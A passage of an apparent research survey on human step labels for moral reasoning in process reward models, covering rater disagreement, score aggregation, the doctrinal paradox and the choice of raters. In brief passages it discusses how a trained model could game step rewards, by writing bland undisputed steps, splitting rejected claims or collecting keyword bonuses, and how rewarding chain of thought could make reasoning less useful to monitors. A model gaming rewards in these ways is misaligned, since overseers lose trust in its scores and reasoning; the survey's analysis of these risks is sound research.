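Abstention always raises agreement because it removes disagreements, so the increase doesn't show that the remaining labels are more accurate. When Dsouza and Kovatchev removed the pairs on which students differed most, about a tenth of the data, kappa rose from 0.48 to 0.70 for ratings and from 0.43 to 0.72 for direct choices. In mathematics, where answers can be checked, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* reports that filtering automatic step labels by consensus can make them more reliable.

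For moral reasoning, the lost tenth could matter a great deal, because if the disputes are mostly about weighing, abstention removes most of the weighing steps. The reward model will still score every later weighing step, based on what it learned from facts and rule applications. To abstain in use as well as in training, it would need a separate way to flag steps that people are likely to dispute.

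### Tests on other disputed tasks

No study appears to have compared these treatments on step labels for moral arguments. The closest tests use other tasks on which people disagree.

Ruiz and colleagues tested whether scoring each step of a model's reasoning helps the model predict the distribution of human ratings. The four datasets covered sarcasm, irony, whether two questions mean the same thing, and whether one sentence follows from another. A language model made ten predictions for each item and explained each one step by step. A second model marked every step as great, okay or bad, and the team kept the prediction whose steps had the highest average score.

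On two sets of mathematics problems, the same method raised the rate of correct answers by 14% and 18%, but it made almost no difference on the disputed tasks. For sarcasm, the average distance between the predicted and actual distributions was 1.00 for a single prediction and 1.01 for the one of ten whose steps scored highest. Averaging the ten predictions reduced the distance to 0.91. Always picking the best of the ten would have reduced it to 0.51, so good predictions were available, but the step scores didn't identify them.

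Ruiz and colleagues see no conflict in principle between scoring steps and respecting different perspectives. They noticed that the steps were vaguer than in mathematics, and so harder to judge. They also suspect that the models had little training on this kind of problem. Their step scores came from a language model, so the result does not show that a scoring model trained on human labels would fail too.

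They also asked the model to predict each rater's own label. On irony, its single predictions were wrong 43% of the time, compared with 30% for always guessing the rater's most common label. This tested prompting, and a model trained on each rater's labels might do better.

A team that can't afford many raters per step might ask a language model to estimate the share of raters who would accept it. Ni and colleagues tested such estimates on hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot answers, using models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. They compared models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, with more conventional chatbots.

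The reasoning models came closer to the real split in 62% of comparisons on a random sample of items, but in only 18% on items where at least a third of raters had dissented. Asking the conventional chatbots to reason step by step usually improved their estimates, so reasoning itself doesn't explain the poor results. Ni and colleagues suggest that the cause may be training on problems with a single right answer. If the same pattern holds for moral steps, these models would estimate the split least accurately on heavily disputed steps, where soft labels matter most.

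### One disputed step in a whole argument

Developers often need one score for a whole argument, for example to choose the best of several answers. *SPARE* (2025), a method for labelling steps automatically, notes that this score is commonly the minimum or the product of the step scores. Lambert lists the mean, the minimum and a weighted sum that favours later steps.

The choice matters when raters dispute one step. In the table, the other five steps of a six-step argument each score 0.95, and the last column shows the same argument without the weighing step.

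| Method | Weighing scores 0.95 | Weighing scores 0.60 | No weighing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| Minimum | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Mean | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Weighted mean (step 1 counts once, step 6 six times) | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.95 |

The disputed step lowers the mean by only 0.06 but cuts the product by more than a third. The effect on the mean is somewhat larger if later steps count for more, because the weighing of considerations tends to come near the end of an argument.

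If each score is the probability that a step is correct, and errors are independent, the product of the scores is the probability that every step is correct. The product is misleading when the scores are shares of raters who disagree on principle. Suppose the same 60% of raters accept steps 3 and 5, and everyone accepts the other steps. Then 60% of raters accept the whole argument, but the product is 0.36. The minimum score is 0.6, which matches the share who accept the argument, but it would be too high if different raters rejected the two steps.

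The model is unlikely to learn this overlap by itself. According to *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), conventional process reward models learn to classify steps without modelling how neighbouring parts of the reasoning depend on each other.

Ruiz and colleagues found that the mean of the step scores worked better than the product in their experiments. This may be because they scored a great step as 1 and both okay and bad steps as 0, so a single okay step reduced the product to zero.

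### Could optimisation favour steps that nobody disputes?

In every row of the table, the argument without a weighing step scores higher than the argument with a disputed weighing step. A developer who picks the highest-scoring answer would tend to pick arguments that avoid weighing, and a model trained on the scores could learn to write them. The model could also replace step 5 with "Both honesty and her distress matter", which nearly everyone would accept but which doesn't resolve the conflict between the two.

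This hypothesis does not seem to have been tested directly. Good instructions might prevent the problem. If raters give no credit to a step that is true but adds nothing to the argument, the bland replacement will score badly. Raters would also need a way to penalise an argument for a missing step, which ordinary step labels don't provide.

*Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* (2026), by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, offers indirect evidence. They trained models using the rubrics from *MoReBench* as rewards, and a method that pursued the highest reward did better than one that preserves a variety of good answers. On the main set of cases, the first method raised one model's average score from 0.37 to 0.67, while the second raised it to 0.61. The researchers had expected moral reasoning to benefit from preserving variety, because moral questions seem to allow more than one good answer.

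Zhang and colleagues also mapped the meanings of high-scoring answers to six moral cases and found them more tightly clustered than high-scoring solutions to mathematics problems. The hypothesis would predict this, but there is another explanation. Each case has a single rubric, so answers that satisfy it must mention many of the same considerations. The experiment did not measure whether people would dispute the high-scoring answers.

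Training can also magnify small differences in scores. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, the model writes several answers to the same question. GRPO calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If four answers score 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.83, the best one gets an advantage of about 1.73. It gets the same advantage if the scores are 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.90. A gap of 0.03 caused by one rater's mistake can therefore influence training as strongly as a large difference in quality.

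*Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a related problem outside ethics. When a general language model replaced a specially trained scorer of reasoning, average performance fell from 54.89% to 51.54%. The paper suggests that the general model's scores were noisier and that comparing answers within small groups amplified the noise.

### Existing rewards for moral reasoning

Most published rewards for moral reasoning don't use human step labels. In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2025) trained a small language model to reason according to one of three theories: utilitarianism, deontology or virtue ethics. They started with 680 dilemmas chosen because people had disagreed about the right action. Claude Sonnet 4 then reasoned through each dilemma under each theory and picked an action, which became the correct answer for that theory.

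The model in training earned 3 points for choosing the matching action, lost 1 for choosing the other, and lost 3 if its choice was unclear. It also earned 0.3 points for each of the theory's keywords that appeared in its reasoning, up to 2 points. An and Du correctly note that keywords can't make up for a wrong action, since a wrong action with the full keyword bonus earns 1 point, less than the 3 for a right action with no keywords. But among answers with the right action, only keywords can raise the reward from 3 to as much as 5, and a model could earn those points without making any valid inference.

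An and Du trained the models on 119 dilemmas and tested them on 50 others. The score for utilitarian choices rose from 0.207 to 0.964 and the score for deontological choices from 0.207 to 0.657, while training on virtue ethics brought no improvement. These are the best scores reached at any point during training, so they are probably a little too high. They measure whether the models chose the same actions as Claude Sonnet 4, not whether their reasoning was sound.

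An and Du don't report checking Claude's answers against people's, and such a check could matter. In one dilemma, a wounded enemy soldier will soon be able to fight again, and the recorded utilitarian answer is to kill him. But a utilitarian might well object that armies which kill the wounded cause more suffering in the long run.

*Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) scores the reasoning more directly. It trains models on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a repeated game in which two players choose whether to cooperate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores their reasoning from 0 to 4 on points such as whether it is consistent with deontology and supports the chosen action. According to the paper, nobody has validated this judge against human moral judgments.

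In *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), the model in training judges whether its own answers meet the dataset's ethical criteria, and the reward depends on how strongly it favours "yes" over "no". If only those two replies are possible, a probability of "yes" above about 73% gives a reward of 2.5, a probability below about 38% gives −1, and anything in between gives −0.5. An answer with a 60% probability of "yes" is therefore penalised. These probabilities reflect one model's uncertainty rather than disagreement among people, but a similar rule applied to the share of raters who approve a step would directly penalise disputed steps.

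*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) also uses rewards that the model supplies itself. Its training set pairs 156 dilemmas from classic books with five ethical theories. A logic program checked that each dilemma contains two duties that can be fulfilled separately but not together. This check establishes that the duties conflict, but not which argument about them is better. The paper's subtitle describes the trained models as "decisive but pliable".

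The rewards used by Zhang and colleagues have a closer link to human judgment, because experts wrote the criteria and their weights. The reward is

reward = share of desirable weight earned − share of undesirable weight incurred

An expert's decision to weight a criterion 3 instead of 1 therefore directly affects training. But a small language model decides whether each answer meets the criteria. Zhang and colleagues trained this judge on GPT-5's decisions, and it agreed with GPT-5 87.07% of the time on the main cases and 69.21% on the cases that name a moral theory. These figures measure the judge's agreement with GPT-5, not with people. If the percentages count individual criteria, the judge would differ from GPT-5 on about six of every 20 criteria in the theory cases.

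AMAeval's classifier remains the closest thing to a process reward model for moral argument with a direct human check.

### Scoring the whole argument instead

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* that step labels are unsuitable for open-ended questions, which often have no single path to a solution and no steps that a judge can verify in isolation. They favor judging whether the reasoning as a whole takes account of the user's aims, the constraints and the trade-offs.

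The method starts with pairs of answers in which people or a model preferred one. GPT-4o turns each pair into a checklist of the considerations that made the preferred answer better. During training, another language model gives the whole reasoning 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 points on each item. An average of 6 or below becomes a reward of 0, an average of 8 becomes 0.5, and an average of 10 becomes 1. The method then subtracts the part of this reward that the quality of the final answer predicts.

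Liu and colleagues tried the checklist reward on five models. GPT-4.1 compared answers from versions trained with and without it, and the checklist versions won more often than they lost, by 8 to 11 percentage points on average. The main results support the checklist, but they don't show that it is better than step labels because they don't compare it with a process reward model.

With the checklist, as with a rubric, two raters who weigh the patient's wishes and the family's concern differently could still give the reasoning the same score, and a dispute over the weighing step could not cancel the credit for everything else. But the checklist would also give little guidance on whether the weighing was right. Raters would instead disagree about which of the two original answers was better, since someone who sided with the family might have preferred the other one.

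Developers also have a reason not to reward a model's private reasoning at all. The model may learn to write what scores well, which would make the reasoning less useful to people who monitor it for signs of bad behaviour. OpenAI said in September 2026 that during reinforcement learning it does not show its automated graders the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before its answer. A developer with the same policy could still use moral step labels to train a model on the arguments in its answers, or to check its private reasoning without rewarding it.

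## Why majority votes on steps can contradict each other

Three raters can each label an argument consistently and still produce majority labels that contradict each other. Legal scholars noticed this problem in courts where several judges decide a case together. Kornhauser and Sager (1986) criticized theories of how such courts work for ignoring that the judges decide as a group.

*Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) retells an example in which a court must hold a defendant liable if, and only if, there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. One judge believes both. Another believes that the contract was valid but the defendant kept to it. The third believes that the defendant's conduct would have broken the contract, but that the contract was invalid. Each condition wins by two votes to one, yet only one judge finds the defendant liable. The defendant is therefore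 liable if the court counts votes on the conditions, but not if it counts votes on the outcome. According to *The doctrinal paradox* (2018), Kornhauser gave the problem that name in 1992.

The same thing can happen in the diagnosis case. Suppose, for simplicity, that each rater accepts the conclusion in step 6 exactly when they accept both the rule in step 3 and its application in step 4.

| Rater | Step 3: respect requires telling competent patients | Step 4: the family's request is not her wish | Step 6: the doctor should ask her and tell her |
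|---|---|---|---|
| A | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| B | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| C | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| Majority | Accepts, 2 to 1 | Accepts, 2 to 1 | Rejects, 2 to 1 |

No rater has made a logical mistake. B may think a family normally speaks for a sick relative, and C may think the family is entitled to decide regardless of what the patient wants. The majority labels conflict because A and B form the majority for step 3, A and C form the majority for step 4, and only A accepts both.

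### List and Pettit's theorem

List and Pettit proved that changing the voting threshold can't solve the problem in general. Their theorem covers groups of two or more people who judge at least two independent claims, the claim that both are true, and the claim that they are not both true. No method of combining yes-or-no judgments on these claims can always meet all six requirements below. The last column applies each requirement to step labels, which List and Pettit did not discuss.

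| Requirement | Meaning | What a labelling project could do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The method works for any group of people whose own judgments are consistent | Use majority votes only when raters' views fit a suitable pattern |
| Anonymity | It doesn't matter who cast which vote | Let one senior rater decide |
| Systematicity | The same voting rule applies to every claim | Vote on the steps and derive the conclusion |
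| Completeness | The group accepts every claim or its opposite | Leave disputed steps unlabelled |
| Consistency | The group never accepts both a claim and its opposite | Tolerate contradictory labels |
| Deductive closure | The group accepts whatever follows from the claims it accepts | Accept steps 3 and 4 without accepting the conclusion |

The votes of A, B and C show why the requirements clash. Under anonymity and systematicity, the group's verdict on a claim can depend only on how many people accept it. Two people accept step 3, two accept step 4, and two accept the claim that steps 3 and 4 are not both right. The group must therefore accept all three claims or reject all three.

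The group would contradict itself by accepting all three. If it rejects all three, completeness forces it to accept that both steps are right, which implies step 3, which it has rejected. The proof extends to any larger odd number of raters by adding pairs in which one person accepts both steps and the other rejects both. With an even number, the raters can split equally over whether both steps are right, and the group then has to treat two opposite claims the same way.

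The theorem applies only to yes-or-no judgments. Soft labels avoid the contradiction because they record shares, and two-thirds of raters can accept each of two steps while one-third accept both. The contradiction returns when a developer converts those shares into "sound" and "unsound" with a cut-off at one half.

### What a labelling project could give up

According to List and Pettit, majority votes are always consistent when the raters can be lined up so that, for every claim, those who accept it are all on one side and those who reject it are all on the other. If the number of raters is odd, the majority's labels are then the same as the middle rater's. Raters who differ only in strictness would fit this pattern, but A, B and C don't fit it in any order. Discussion might bring raters closer to it.

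Giving up anonymity works if one rater's labels decide every result. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) mentions a milder version in which more experienced raters count for more. This may improve the labels, but it doesn't guarantee consistency. If A's vote counted one and a half times, B and C could still outvote A on the conclusion, and each step would still have a majority of the weighted vote.

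A project can also require a very large majority before it accepts a claim. List and Pettit report that, with k claims, requiring a majority of more than (k − 1)/k guarantees consistency. Fewer than 1/k of the raters then reject each accepted claim, so at least one rater must accept them all, and that rater's views are consistent. For a six-step argument, the threshold is more than five-sixths, which means at least nine of ten raters. List and Pettit warn that a group with such a demanding rule would rarely decide anything, though a labelling project can carry on with steps unlabelled.

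List and Pettit find giving up consistency or deductive closure unattractive, since the resulting judgments could hardly guide action. But a project that takes a majority vote on each step and never compares the results accepts the risk of such judgments.

### Voting on the steps or on the conclusion

Premise-based voting keeps the majority labels on steps 3 and 4 and derives the conclusion from them. In the example, the group accepts that the doctor should tell the patient. This method suits projects meant to supervise reasoning, because a majority has approved each reason for the conclusion. The obvious objection is that two of the three raters reject that conclusion.

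The mismatch can be even worse with more premises. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. One thinks the danger isn't serious enough, another thinks the device won't work well enough, and the third thinks the loss of pay is too great. Each condition for buying the device still has a two-to-one majority, so premise-based voting approves a sacrifice that all three employees oppose.

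The result also depends on which claims count as premises, and List and Pettit point out that people may disagree about this. For example, a rater who is certain that the doctor should stay silent may take that as evidence against step 3. The result also depends on how a model divides its argument. If it had combined steps 3 and 4 into one sentence, only A would have accepted that sentence, and the majority label would have been "unsound".

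Conclusion-based voting counts only the votes on step 6, so the group rejects the conclusion. It never approves a verdict that most raters oppose. It is also the more cautious method in this kind of case because, as *A general method for deciding about logically constrained issues* (2010) observes, any conclusion it accepts would also pass under premise-based voting. However, *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) notes that it always leaves the group's judgment incomplete. An incomplete judgment may be enough for a court, but not for a process reward model, because the method produces no step labels to train on.

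*Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* (List, 2002) builds on work by Luc Bovens and Wlodek Rabinowicz to compare how often the two methods reach the right conclusion. List assumed that each premise is either true or false, that each person is more likely to be right than wrong about it, and that all their judgments are independent. The table applies his model to three raters who are each right about a step 65% of the time.

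| Method | Right conclusion when both steps are sound | Right conclusion when one step is unsound |
|---|---|---|
| Premise-based | 52% | 80% |
| Conclusion-based | 38% | 87% |

When both steps are sound, the gap grows with the number of raters. With 101 raters, premise-based voting would be right almost every time, but conclusion-based voting would be right only about 6% of the time. The second figure is so low because each rater has a 42% chance of accepting both steps. Conclusion-based voting does better when a step is unsound, but partly by luck, because a rater can reject the argument by objecting to the wrong step. List shows that premise-based voting is always at least as good at reaching the right conclusion for the right reasons.

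This is a good argument for premise-based voting when raters disagree because of independent errors. It is much weaker when they disagree on principle, because assuming that each rater is usually correct may favour the more common moral view.

### Keeping each rater's whole chain of labels

A project can also store each rater's labels separately. Here, A accepts everything, B rejects step 4 and the conclusion, and C rejects step 3 and the conclusion. Each rater's labels are consistent, and together they show that most raters reject the argument but disagree about where it fails. However, a developer who needs one label per step still doesn't have it.

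Conitzer and colleagues describe a common way to get a single answer, which is to choose the consistent set of labels closest to what people said. If closeness means the fewest changed labels, this method produces a three-way tie in the example. Adopting any one rater's chain changes four of the other raters' labels, while rejecting everything changes five labels in total. The method could still give a clear answer in a larger group.

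*The One and the Many* (Kornhauser and Sager, 1993) argues that neither way of counting votes is always better for courts. Kornhauser and Sager suggest that judges should vote on which method to use, after discussing such matters as whether the outcome or the reasons are more important and how serious the consequences are. Reasons are important for training a process reward model, which favours voting on steps. But unlike a court, which must decide the case, a labelling project can keep the full record and use different parts of it for different purposes.

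It is also debatable whether a pool of raters needs a consistent joint view. *On the many as one*, a reply to a later paper by Kornhauser and Sager, asks whether we should expect courts and legislatures to act with one mind, which it doesn't expect of people in a market. Raters are more like people in a market, since nobody asks them for a joint opinion. But the model trained on their labels may give every user the same argument. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes how common training methods compress people's preferences into a single score that applies to everyone. This compression can hide contradictions in the labels without resolving them.

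### What the reward model learns

If raters label the conclusion, step 6, by whether they accept it, a reward model learns to give high scores to steps 3 and 4 and a low score to a conclusion that follows from them. The majority labels don't distinguish this from a case in which the conclusion doesn't follow.

If raters mark step 6 only by whether it follows from the earlier steps, all three can call it sound. The labels then no longer contradict each other, and every step has a "sound" majority. A reward model that learned these labels perfectly would give the argument full marks, although two of the three raters each reject part of it.

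Stopping at the first error, as the raters of PRM800K did, creates a different distortion. C stops at step 3 and B stops at step 4, so step 4 gets one vote each way. Only A reaches the conclusion and labels it sound, which makes the vote unanimous. The raters most likely to reject the conclusion stopped before they could label it.

In longer arguments, objections can be spread across more steps. Suppose five steps are open to dispute and a different fifth of the raters rejects each one. Every step then has 80% support, but no rater accepts the whole argument. Soft labels would correctly record the 80% support for each step, but not whether the same raters objected each time, so they wouldn't show that every rater rejected a step.

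*Reasoning Consensus* (Parulekar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses similar counts for models instead of people. Its system merges equivalent steps from several models' reasoning and weights each step by how many of the original chains support it. Users can see which steps have wide support, but two steps can both have high counts even if few chains contain both.

A language model trained on step scores might learn to exploit the difference, for instance by splitting a claim that most people reject into two that most people accept. This is a conjecture, and raters might notice the split. Developers could check for this by also asking each rater whether she accepts the argument as a whole.

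### When it happens and how often

With an odd number of raters and two steps, the paradox occurs exactly when a majority accepts each step but only a minority accepts both. It can't occur if every rater accepts one of the steps, because the vote on the conclusion then matches the vote on the other step. So it can't occur in an argument where the raters disagree only about the weighing.

The simplified example also overstates the risk, because raters who reject a step can still accept the conclusion for another reason, as an act utilitarian might. If enough raters do this, the conclusion gets a majority too, even though most raters reject the argument for it.

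List calculated how often the paradox would occur if each rater's set of judgments were drawn at random. These are some of his results, restated for steps 3 and 4:

| Chance that a rater accepts both steps / only step 3 / only step 4 / neither | 3 raters | 11 raters | 101 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% / 25% / 25% / 25% | 9% | 22% | 25% |
| 55% / 20% / 20% / 5% | 13% | 30% | 16% |
| 49% / 20% / 20% / 11% | 12% | 36% | 58% |
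| 33% / 33% / 33% / 1% | 22% | 62% | 99.9% |

In very large groups, the probability in the second row falls to zero because more than half of raters accept both steps, while in the last two rows it rises to 100%. Liu and Xia (2021), in *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox*, extended this kind of analysis to any number of premises and to people with different, related views, and found that the risk disappears as groups grow under some conditions but persists under others. Labelling projects usually have small panels, where the paradox is possible even if most people in the population accept the whole argument.

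The cause of disagreement also matters. If three raters label a six-step argument in which every step is sound, and independent errors limit agreement between any two raters to 80% of labels, there is about a 32% chance that every step wins a majority while at least two raters each reject at least one step. The majority labels are correct in these cases because the rejections are individual errors. If the same 80% agreement comes from a fixed minority who reject every step, the chance is zero. Principled disagreement causes the paradox when people with different moral views object to different steps, as philosophers from different traditions probably would in the diagnosis case.

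There is little evidence from real groups, which Liu and Xia attribute to a lack of datasets. David Cohen found eleven United States Supreme Court cases before 2010 with a related paradox, in which the court held that a precedent was good law and that it applied to the case, but did not uphold it. These cases show that such conflicts happen, but their frequency can't be calculated without knowing how many cases could have produced one.

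List cites a study of three environmental proposals on the ballot in California in 1990. Voters passed two and rejected one, but fewer than 6% of the voters sampled had voted that way on all three. This suggests how easily separate majorities can produce a combination that few people want, although it was not an actual doctrinal paradox because nobody voted on the combination itself.

No comparable figure seems to exist for labels on moral reasoning. A team that keeps each rater's labels could calculate one by finding the arguments in which each step won a majority, then counting how many of those had a majority of raters who accepted every step.

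## Whose judgments should define a correct step

Even if developers combine raters' votes sensibly, they may have chosen the wrong raters. They could rely on trained ethicists, a representative sample of the public, the people a decision affects, or the user who wants the advice. They could also record who accepts each step instead of picking a single standard.

In *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) distinguish two reasons for accepting a moral judgment one disagrees with. One is that the person who made it is more likely to be right, which is why passengers defer to a pilot. The other is that the procedure that produced it was fair, which is why voters accept the result of an election their side lost. The argument for letting ethicists define a correct step depends on the first reason, and the argument for letting the public define it depends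 mostly on the second.

### Trained ethicists

In *Moral Experts* (1972), the philosopher Peter Singer argued that moral philosophers have a special claim to expertise because they know moral concepts and arguments well and have time to gather information and think. He concluded that they should reach well-founded conclusions more often than people who lack these advantages. An ethicist would probably notice sooner than most people that step 4 of the diagnosis case has a gap, because the patient may have refused the news separately.

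MedEthEx, an early program, put this idea into practice. As Schuster and Kilov describe it, a medical ethicist rated how strongly each of four duties applied to the possible responses to a case, then said which response was right. The program then worked out a rule that reproduced her verdicts. It needed one definite verdict per case, so it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed.

The philosopher Sarah McGrath points out that moral expertise is hard to check. A biopsy can show which of two dermatologists is right about a mole, but no comparable test would show which of two ethicists is right about step 5, the claim that the duty to tell outweighs sparing the patient distress. Michael Cholbi adds that people who aren't moral experts may have no way to recognise those who are. A qualifying test for raters doesn't solve this, because the same problem arises in choosing who writes the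 answer key.

David Archard (2011) argues against deferring to philosophers on moral questions. In his view, philosophers ultimately anchor their theories in common-sense morality, which ordinary people already know and use, so philosophers have no separate source of moral knowledge. He thinks neither disagreement among philosophers nor the difficulty of identifying experts is a decisive objection.

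Singer's defenders can reply that common-sense beliefs often conflict, and that training helps people find the conflicts. Suppose a rater believes that patients may refuse chemotherapy and also that families may hide a prognosis. An ethicist could point out that a patient who doesn't know her prognosis can't make an informed refusal. The rater then has a reason to revise at least one of her beliefs, but she can't determine which one by logic alone.

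This reply gives much more reason to trust the ethicist's inferences than her premises. Her training is a good reason to trust her on whether the rule in step 3 follows from respect for persons, but a weaker reason to trust her on how much the patient's distress should count. Philosophers' judgments about cases also change with the order and wording of the cases, and a pool like the one for *MoReBench* comes largely from three English-speaking countries.

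Alison Hills has a different worry about deferring to experts. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), she argues that testimony can give someone moral knowledge but not moral understanding, which requires grasping the reasons and being able to apply them to similar cases. A rater who marks step 5 sound only because the ethicists' key does may not know how to judge a similar step when the patient is frailer or the news less certain. Users of the trained model are better off if it shows its reasoning, because they can assess the reasons instead of taking its verdict on trust.

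Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, propose a way to use expert skill without making one theory the standard. They would break a model's moral justification into steps and compare its performance at each step with that of expert humans, under a range of moral theories. In their survey of 69 papers on the moral competence of language models, 52 compared the models' verdicts with a reference answer, and 27 evaluated the quality of their reasoning. The proposal would produce something like framework-relative labels, but it does not specify which theory to use when a user names none.

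### What perceived expertise doesn't prove

If lay people could recognise good moral reasoning, developers could use their ratings to choose experts, or do without experts. In *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise* (2025), Danica Dillion and colleagues asked 900 people recruited online to rate advice on 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. The advice came from either Appiah or GPT-4o. According to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, people rated the model's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. The Decoder reports no significant difference in how nuanced they found the model's advice and Appiah's.

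A high rating for correctness shows that readers found the advice convincing, not that it was right. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that someone reading quickly might have trouble accepting an answer that Appiah had thought about for a long time. If Singer is right about the value of time and practice, we should expect some such disagreements, and they would lower the ethicist's ratings.

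Readers may also be responding to style. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults rated moral evaluations without knowing which came from GPT-4 and which from people, and they preferred GPT-4's. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the preference to how the answers were written.

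*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) included people with more experience of ethical decisions. The researchers showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies so that it could imitate his style, then asked readers whether its advice or Appiah's was more useful. Lay people chose the model's advice 59.6% of the time, MBA students 51.3%, and a panel of academics and clergy 55.5%. Only the lay people's preference was statistically significant. Only 11 experts on the panel made this comparison, so their result is compatible with a clear preference for either source.

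An answer can also be useful without being sound. A worried relative might find it useful because it is kind and practical, even if one of its steps doesn't follow. Researchers could test expertise better by planting known flaws in otherwise good arguments and counting how many of the flaws lay readers and ethicists each find. This would measure skill in inference but not authority over premises, because nobody could plant a "wrong" weighing without first deciding which weighing is right.

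### A representative public

One argument for asking the public is that a large group can be more accurate than its members. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong and their errors are independent, the majority of a large group will almost always be right. With 101 independent voters, the majority is right about 98% of the time if each voter is right 60% of the time, but only about 2% of the time if each is right 40% of the time. Schuster and Kilov point out that a whole society might, for instance, undervalue old people, and that nobody could verify this error the way they could verify that a face had been misidentified.

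Many supporters of public input argue for it on grounds other than accuracy. The philosopher Iason Gabriel argues that since people can't agree on which moral theory is true, developers should look for principles that people widely regard as fair. This view supports asking everyone, but the result depends on what the public gets to judge.

The AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project ran the best-known early exercise in public input in 2023. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to assess its own answers. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe in *Collective Constitutional AI* how 1,002 American adults helped to write an alternative. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, but the team screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI and had no data on race.

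Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short rules, such as one against racist or sexist remarks, and could add their own after 30 votes. The team removed duplicate, irrelevant and offensive statements, which left 275. A clustering method then divided participants into two groups with different voting patterns, and each rule received a score:

score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

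A rule passed if the two groups' acceptance rates, multiplied together, reached about 0.72. Acceptance by roughly 85% of each group was enough, but 80% of each was not, since 0.8 × 0.8 is 0.64. The process was considerably stricter than majority rule, though *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes it as a kind of majority rule. If fewer than about 72% of one group accepted a rule, it failed even when everyone in the other group accepted it.

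The cut-off protects minorities, but it favours uncontroversial rules. According to Schuster and Kilov, the two groups disagreed on whether an AI should put the common good above individual preferences or rights. A rule about weighing the patient's claims against her family's could easily miss the cut-off because of similar disagreement, and the constitution would then give little guidance on step 5. Participants also voted on rules without judging any arguments for them.

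Two years later, OpenAI had people judge specific answers for *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. About a third lived in the United States, and all of them could read English. For each prompt, they ranked four answers, explained their ranking, scored ready-made rubric items and wrote their own.

OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. People's rankings matched the model's about 80% of the time. If the figure counts pairs of answers, random rankings would have matched half the time. The rankings differed mainly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience.

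OpenAI used participants' reasons to check whether the public supported proposed changes to the Model Spec, but participants didn't label the steps of the model's reasoning. Two participants could have ranked the same answer first for opposite reasons. OpenAI also acknowledges that it didn't show participants the final proposals to check that it had understood their views, and that it left disagreement among participants for future research.

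Schuster and Kilov object that exercises like these don't make a model's decisions democratically legitimate. Voters in a referendum know which policy they are voting on, but people who supply training data can't foresee what a system will learn from it. Even people who vote on a model's constitution can't tell how the model will apply it to a particular case.

Public step labels would answer part of this objection. A person who accepts step 3 of the diagnosis case knows which reason she has endorsed and in which circumstances, but she can't know how the reward model will score a similar rule about, say, a patient with dementia. Developers could show her some of those later scores and let her object.

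### The people affected

In a representative sample, most of the votes come from people who have never faced the decision being judged. *Collective Constitutional AI* notes that the people most affected by a harm are well placed to recognise it. For the diagnosis case, a developer might therefore ask people with terminal illnesses, relatives who have cared for them, and doctors who have delivered such diagnoses.

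Jury learning is a technical method for choosing raters case by case. Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced it in *Jury Learning* (2022), using the example of toxic online comments. It works in four stages:

1. Raters label many items, and the team keeps a record of who gave each label and some facts about each rater.
2. A model learns to predict how each of these raters would label a new item.
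3. The developer specifies the jury, for example that half its members should be women.
4. The system picks raters who fit that description, predicts their labels and combines them into a verdict, repeating the process with different jurors to get a stable result.

Like earlier rater-specific models, jury learning predicts individual raters' labels, but it also requires the developer to specify whose labels should decide the result. Practitioners who tried it chose diverse juries, which changed 14% of the classifications.

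One objection is that whoever chooses the jury's members largely determines its verdict. The effect could be large. If juries of 11 were drawn at random from the European American respondents to the Los Angeles survey by Blackhall and colleagues, about 91% of the juries would have a majority for telling the patient that she will probably die. If they were drawn from the Korean American respondents, about 15% would.

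Defenders of jury learning can answer that every project has a jury, even if it consists of whoever signed up for the work. Jury learning at least makes the jury's composition visible, so others can criticise it or see what happens when it changes. This is a good reply to the charge of hidden bias, but it doesn't show how to choose the right jury. In a medical case, the patient, her family and her doctor are all affected, and they may disagree.

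The jurors' labels are also predictions. Members of the same ethnic group often disagreed in the Los Angeles survey, so a system that predicted labels mainly from group membership would often misrepresent individuals. For real decisions, a team could check the predicted labels on disputed steps by asking some of the actual raters.

### The user's own standard

Someone who asks for help with a moral decision may want help reasoning from her own values. If she thinks honesty matters more than comfort, a model that steers her towards how a thousand strangers would weigh the two seems intrusive. A personal reward model would score steps by what she would accept on reflection.

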